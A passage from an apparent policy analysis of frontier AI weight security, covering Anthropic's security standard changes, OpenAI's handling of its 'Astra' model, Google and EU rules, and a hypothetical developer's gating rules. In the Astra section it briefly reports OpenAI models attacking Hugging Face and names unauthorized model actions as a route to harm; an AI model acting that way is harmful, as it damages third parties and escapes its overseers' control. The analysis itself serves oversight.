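Both 2026 reports list the same ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, approval by a second person and hourly logins for privileged accounts. In February, the only redaction marked in the list concerned approval by a second person. In August, Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. There are good reasons to hide a defense's weak points from thieves, but without the caveats a reader can't tell a working control from one with many exceptions. Somebody outside the company should therefore read them in full. The Long-Term Benefit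 Trust could have requested an external review of the August report but had not, according to thezvi.

The February report also says that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy tied ASL-3 to specific lists of required controls, which the company found "overly rigid" and dropped while keeping the ASL-3 name. Without a fixed list, an auditor has to judge whether the company is highly protected against most attackers, and two honest auditors could easily disagree.

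### The dispute over cloud companies

Critics have accused Anthropic of falling short even of its own standard, which required protection against corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post from November 2025, argues that weights are no safer than the computers that hold them, and Anthropic runs its models on computers owned by cloud companies. The post takes the standard to include espionage teams at those cloud companies. It argues that Anthropic probably couldn't stop them and so was probably violating its policy, though it concedes that the commitment is somewhat ambiguous.

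Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, left a note in reply. One critic in the discussion understood the company's position to be that people at a cloud company with authorized access to the weights count as sophisticated insiders, whom the standard excludes. The critic objected that this removes hundreds of people outside Anthropic from the attackers Anthropic must stop, and that nobody would guess this from the policy. Anthropic's May 2025 report does require its partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs and protections against insiders. These should help against a rogue engineer at a cloud company, but less against executives who decide how the controls work.

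Another critic pointed out that Anthropic had weakened its security requirements at the last minute, and suspected that the company had been out of compliance before the change, but also said that other companies' commitments were worse. The timing is some evidence of a breach but doesn't prove one, since a company may also revise a standard because it has only just worked out what the standard would require.

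Anthropic has since replaced the policy, as Williams and Freund describe, so whether it complied in 2025 may never be settled. The critics have the stronger argument about clarity, because if "insider" can include the managers of another company, Anthropic should have said so in the standard. Outsiders can't determine whether Anthropic breached the standard, because they can't see the contracts or the logs, and the company judged its own compliance.

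### A statement that outsiders can check

A developer can claim to have reached a security level without anyone having assessed whether it has. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls the security of frontier AI companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3, a phrase that could describe a company with every SL3 measure or one that lacks several.

The invented developer's board asks for something more definite. It hires assessors who have no stake in the company, gives them full access, and publishes a statement with their findings:

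> In March, outside assessors examined all 212 machines that hold our strongest model's weights. The required controls worked on 208, and we list the other four below with a date for fixing each. Three teams imitating state attackers failed to steal a decoy, under rules that barred threats and burglary. Employees of our cloud provider can access nine of the machines, and we count these employees as possible thieves. This statement expires in July.

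When 208 of 212 machines pass, the board doesn't count the level as reached until the security team has fixed the other four and the assessors have checked again. A thief needs only one machine and will look for those four, so a result that would be good by the usual standards of corporate reporting isn't enough.

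## Making training and release depend on the level reached

Four of the hypothetical developer's machines failed the outside assessment. These failures don't require the developer to stop anything unless the board also has a gate, a rule that makes training, internal use or release depend on the level of security reached.

A gate needs a trigger, which determines the models it covers, and a required level of security. Someone has to assess whether the developer has reached that level, and the developer has to know in advance what it must do if it hasn't. The rule should also name whoever may waive it. The invented board's gate might read:

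> We treat any new model as dangerous until tests show otherwise. We will not train, store, use or release a dangerous model unless outside assessors have confirmed within the past four months that we meet our limit on weight theft. If they cannot confirm this, we will move all copies to one isolated site within a week, and delete them if we still fail after 90 days. Only the outside panel may waive this rule, and a waiver takes effect after six months.

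A weakness in any part of the rule can let a dangerous model through. If the rule covered only models that the developer had judged dangerous, the developer could avoid it by putting off the judgment. If the only consequence were a delayed launch, the weights would stay in place and thieves could keep trying to steal them. If the chief executive could waive the rule, it would be weakest in the week before a launch. Under the board's rule, getting a waiver takes longer than the time allowed before deletion, so a last-minute request can't save a model.

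At its current rate of 0.24 thefts a year, the developer would fail to meet the rule on the day it took effect. It would then have three months to improve or give up its model.

### Training, internal use and release

Thieves can steal a model's weights as soon as the weights exist. Suppose the developer tests a newly trained model for a month, lets its staff use it for five more months and then releases it. If the theft rate stays at 0.24 a year, the chance of a theft before release is 1 − exp(−0.24 × 0.5), or about 11%. The expected number of thefts in those six months is 0.12, as many as the board's limit of 0.01 a year would allow in twelve years.

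| Gate | Chance of theft before the gate (invented) | What a refusal prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | None, because there are no weights yet | Theft and misuse of the new model | The risk from older models |
| Internal use | 2% | Copies on the machines that staff use | Theft of stored copies |
| Release | 11% | Misuse by customers, and copies on more servers | Theft of stored and internal copies |

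A release gate protects well against misuse by customers but poorly against theft, because a developer that withholds a model still has the weights. If a developer fails the gate and shelves the model for a year, the chance that someone has stolen the weights by the end of that year is about 30%.

A gate at the start of training prevents the most theft, but the developer has to apply it before the model can be tested. The developer can forecast the model's abilities from smaller models, or test saved copies as training proceeds. Testing saved copies is more reliable, but a copy that fails the test is already worth stealing. If the invented model became dangerous two months before its training ended, the chance of theft before release would be 15% instead of 11%. A developer that relies on such tests needs to have secure storage for the weights ready before training starts, because a saved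 copy can still be stolen after the run is paused.

### Anthropic's gate

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 tied the security a model required to the model's capabilities. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic had to protect it to ASL-3, the company's standard for stopping most non-state attackers. A model that dramatically sped up AI research would need at least ASL-4, which was meant to stop states. If Anthropic couldn't show through testing that a model was safely below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it. The tests also had to leave a safety margin, partly because a thief could improve a stolen model later.

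The rule applied to storing a model as well as releasing it. If Anthropic couldn't reach ASL-3 at once, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those were inadequate, it promised to "delete model weights". It would also pause the training of any model that had become as capable as the one awaiting protection. It compared their capability by effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms.

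Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it might relax even this condition if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 but made the standard easier to meet the same month. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. From May 14 it excluded every insider who could get authorized access to the weights. Anthropic says in the policy's change log that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to lead to this. It adds that few employees could steal the weights.

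That reasoning is weak when an employee steals the weights and publishes them. Few employees have access, which limits how likely a theft is, but one leaked copy could give a model without safeguards to anyone with the computers to run it.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its rule tying training and release to security with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For models that could stand in for scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, the recommended protection "would likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic's own plan for the first group is to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could automate AI research, it plans ambitious security projects and closer monitoring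 of its internal work.

The current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and keeps three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make strong safety arguments | To delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
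| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here means able to automate AI research, so neither promise to delay covers a model whose only special danger is helping terrorists make a biological weapon. Anthropic says the first promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

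Neither promise to delay covers a close race against developers whose precautions are weak or unknown, even though that situation led Anthropic to change the policy. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Since April it has also stated that it may pause in other cases, and the current text says it will "strongly consider" doing so. The company can therefore pause in those cases if that is the right choice, but outsiders have no commitment to enforce.

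### OpenAI, Google and the European Union

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets security requirements at two capability levels. A model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research must have a set of listed security controls, including strong login checks, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. OpenAI doesn't state which attackers these controls have to stop. The company hadn't yet decided what security would be enough for a model with "Critical" capability, so it committed to "halt further development" until it had specified the safeguards and controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the document, called this missing standard an important gap.

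Halting until a standard exists is a good default because the developer can't benefit from leaving the standard unwritten. But the requirement is easy to satisfy, since the developer writes the standard and can set it as low as it likes.

OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's old footnote because they set a minimum level of protection, though that minimum depends on the safeguards of the least careful developer.

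Google has moved in two directions. In February 2025 it recommended a security level for each dangerous capability, but Google DeepMind (2025) presented these levels as the minimum that "the field of frontier AI" should apply, which is close to the position Anthropic adopted a year later. Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, raised the security standard for models that people could misuse. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary, the company now commits to "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. RAND assigns roughly those attackers to SL3, so the standard is more ambitious than its name suggests, though it still isn't designed to stop states. Google also now starts assessing and reducing some risks at a lower level of capability, which gives it more time to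 improve its security.

The EU's Code of Practice also lets a developer that signs it continue to develop, sell or use a model only if the developer has found the model's risks acceptable, by criteria that it writes itself. The developer must also set a security goal that states which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders, non-state outsiders and any others it expects. A developer could therefore leave out top-priority state campaigns, which account for half of the invented developer's expected thefts, by arguing that it doesn't expect any. But the duty to protect the weights lasts until the developer deletes or publishes them, so it covers shelved models.

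Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and the buildings that house them, and developers that don't sign the Code must show in another way that they comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's law, but it still bases its own decisions on the *Preparedness Framework*.

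### The release of Astra

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, for the first time in August 2026. Its tests of Astra, an unreleased model, suggested that it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, including encryption and better protection for the weights.

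OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Its models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and afterward it stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to research. On August 18 its largest planned training run and many smaller jobs were still on hold. The large run restarted on August 28. OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra was Critical and released it on September 3, 27 days after first raising the possibility.

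Misuse and the model's own behavior influenced these decisions much more than weight theft did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names two routes to severe harm that safeguards had to cover: malicious users and unauthorized actions by the model. It does not list theft, though a thief with Astra's weights would be a malicious user whom OpenAI could not filter or monitor. Weight security did play a part before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption and stricter access controls for saved copies of the model among the conditions for using Astra inside the company. Staff could use it widely only after it had passed behavioral tests and completed a period of restricted use.

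It is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept to its framework. The company had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and controls, but some training continued throughout. OpenAI could answer that the controls it announced in August were the specification, since it had never promised to publish a standard. But its posts from August and September don't name the attackers the controls must stop, so outsiders can't check whether the controls are adequate. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was still in progress, eleven days after the company said Astra might be Critical.

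Other developers could still copy parts of the method. OpenAI judged each job separately and moved safety research to the secure machines first, so stopping was less disruptive than a complete shutdown would have been. It also made stopping the default when its monitoring system raises an alarm about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. An alarm on a weight server could work the same way.

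### Whether to stop alone

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the world could become less safe, because less careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. Critics reply that a gate on training or release matters only when stopping would set the company back, so a company allowed to waive its gate whenever a competitor is close behind will waive it exactly when it is needed.

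For weight theft, part of this dispute comes down to arithmetic. Suppose the invented developer gives up its model, and some of the thieves who would have attacked it go to a competitor instead. The total number of thefts rises only if

share of attempts that move × (competitor's attack-success probability ÷ developer's own) > 1

Stopping prevents 0.12 thefts a year if half of the attempts move to a competitor that is equally easy to steal from. It adds 0.24 if all of them move and the competitor is twice as easy to steal from. The argument against pausing alone therefore depends on competitors having considerably worse security, which a developer that has just failed its own gate should be slow to assume.

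A board that cared only about staying ahead would probably carry on rather than pause. A developer with a six-month lead that pauses for six months is almost certain to lose the lead, while the invented developer, at 0.24 thefts a year, has only an 11% chance of a theft in that time. Carrying on may not preserve the lead, though, because a single theft could end it overnight. The chance of losing the weights rises to 38% over two years, and the thief may be a state whose precautions are worse than any competitor's.

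Anthropic's argument also covers more than theft. A company that falls behind may lose researchers, customers and influence with lawmakers. These losses are real but hard to estimate, and the people estimating them work for the company that would bear them. Changing a promise openly, as Anthropic did, before having to choose between breaking it and stopping also has some merit. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one careful developer paused while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen.

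OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks without any agreement from competitors, and then released what it called its most capable widely available model. This is good evidence that a leading company can stop for a few weeks without falling behind, but not that it could stop for two years while builders finish an SL5 data center.

A developer should therefore make some promises regardless of what others do. It can refuse to send weights to insecure sites, move them to a safer one and pause for weeks at little risk to its position. A pause of a year or more can more reasonably depend on what competitors do, provided someone outside the company judges the evidence about them and any waiver expires. The invented board's outside panel could judge that evidence for one company. Only a law such as those now before Congress could remove the problem among American developers, by making them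 all stop at the same point.

### Between stopping and carrying on

The invented developer has 90 days before it must delete its strongest model. One option is to release the model to fewer people, as OpenAI did when it gave Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers. A limited release reduces misuse by customers, but a thief who copies the weights gets all of the model's abilities, including those reserved for testers. To reduce the risk of theft, the developer has to limit how many places hold the weights and how many people can reach them.

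The company could sell access to a weaker model and keep the strongest one in a single isolated building for its own research. Suppose the weaker model stays on the present servers, with 0.24 expected thefts a year, and each theft has a 1 in 4,800 chance of leading to a catastrophe. That risk uses up half of the board's tolerance of one catastrophe in 10,000 years. The strongest model may then have at most 0.005 expected thefts a year, half the former limit, because the tolerance covers both models together. To meet the board's limits on financial losses, a theft of the weaker model would also have to cost much less than a theft of the strongest one.

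The developer would probably still struggle to reach 0.005, since state attackers can get into isolated buildings too. A government could help by vetting staff, sharing what it knows about foreign spies or running a secure site that several companies use. If it offered the same help to every developer in the country, none would fall behind a domestic competitor by accepting it. But a government that guards a model may also want to decide who uses it, and may be less willing to see it deleted.

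Developers could also promise to stop together. Anthropic's second promise moves toward this, but such promises can deadlock. If three companies each agree to hold back once the other two have shown strong evidence of good security, each can wait for the others to show theirs first. They could avoid this by giving their evidence to an independent body and agreeing in advance that all three are bound once it confirms that each has met the standard.

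An agreement that included governments could lower the security each developer needs. Anthropic suggests that parties bound by a credible safety regime needn't treat each other as threats to their weights. If states responsible for half of the top-priority campaigns against the invented developer joined and complied, the developer would expect 0.1 such campaigns a year instead of 0.2. It could then tolerate a 5% success rate instead of 2.5% and still meet its target. But it couldn't strengthen its security within a week of learning that a state was cheating.

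### Building before the gate closes

A developer can install encryption in weeks, but a secure building takes years. Suppose the hypothetical developer wants to start training a much more dangerous model in December 2028. If a suitable data center takes 20 months to build and another four to assess, construction has to start by December 2026. If the developer waits until tests of next year's model show the danger, the building won't be finished when training is due to start, and the developer will have to choose between a long pause and a waiver of the security requirement.

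OpenAI recognizes this problem in its plans for AI that improves itself. It wants to have made significant progress on large security investments by the time a model reaches High capability, so that they are ready for a model with Critical capability. This order is sensible, but nobody can measure "significant progress" without a list of what the company must have built when a model reaches High.

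A board can avoid much of the pressure by adding an earlier gate, before the company has spent the money that makes stopping expensive. If the invented developer buys chips that cost $100 million a month and then fails its training gate, it wastes that sum every month it waits, and its executives will have a strong reason to ask for an exception. The board therefore adds a rule that nobody may order chips for the 2028 model until outside engineers confirm that construction of the secure building is on schedule. If the board refused the order, the purchase would be delayed, but the developer would have no idle chips to pay for and no new weights to protect.
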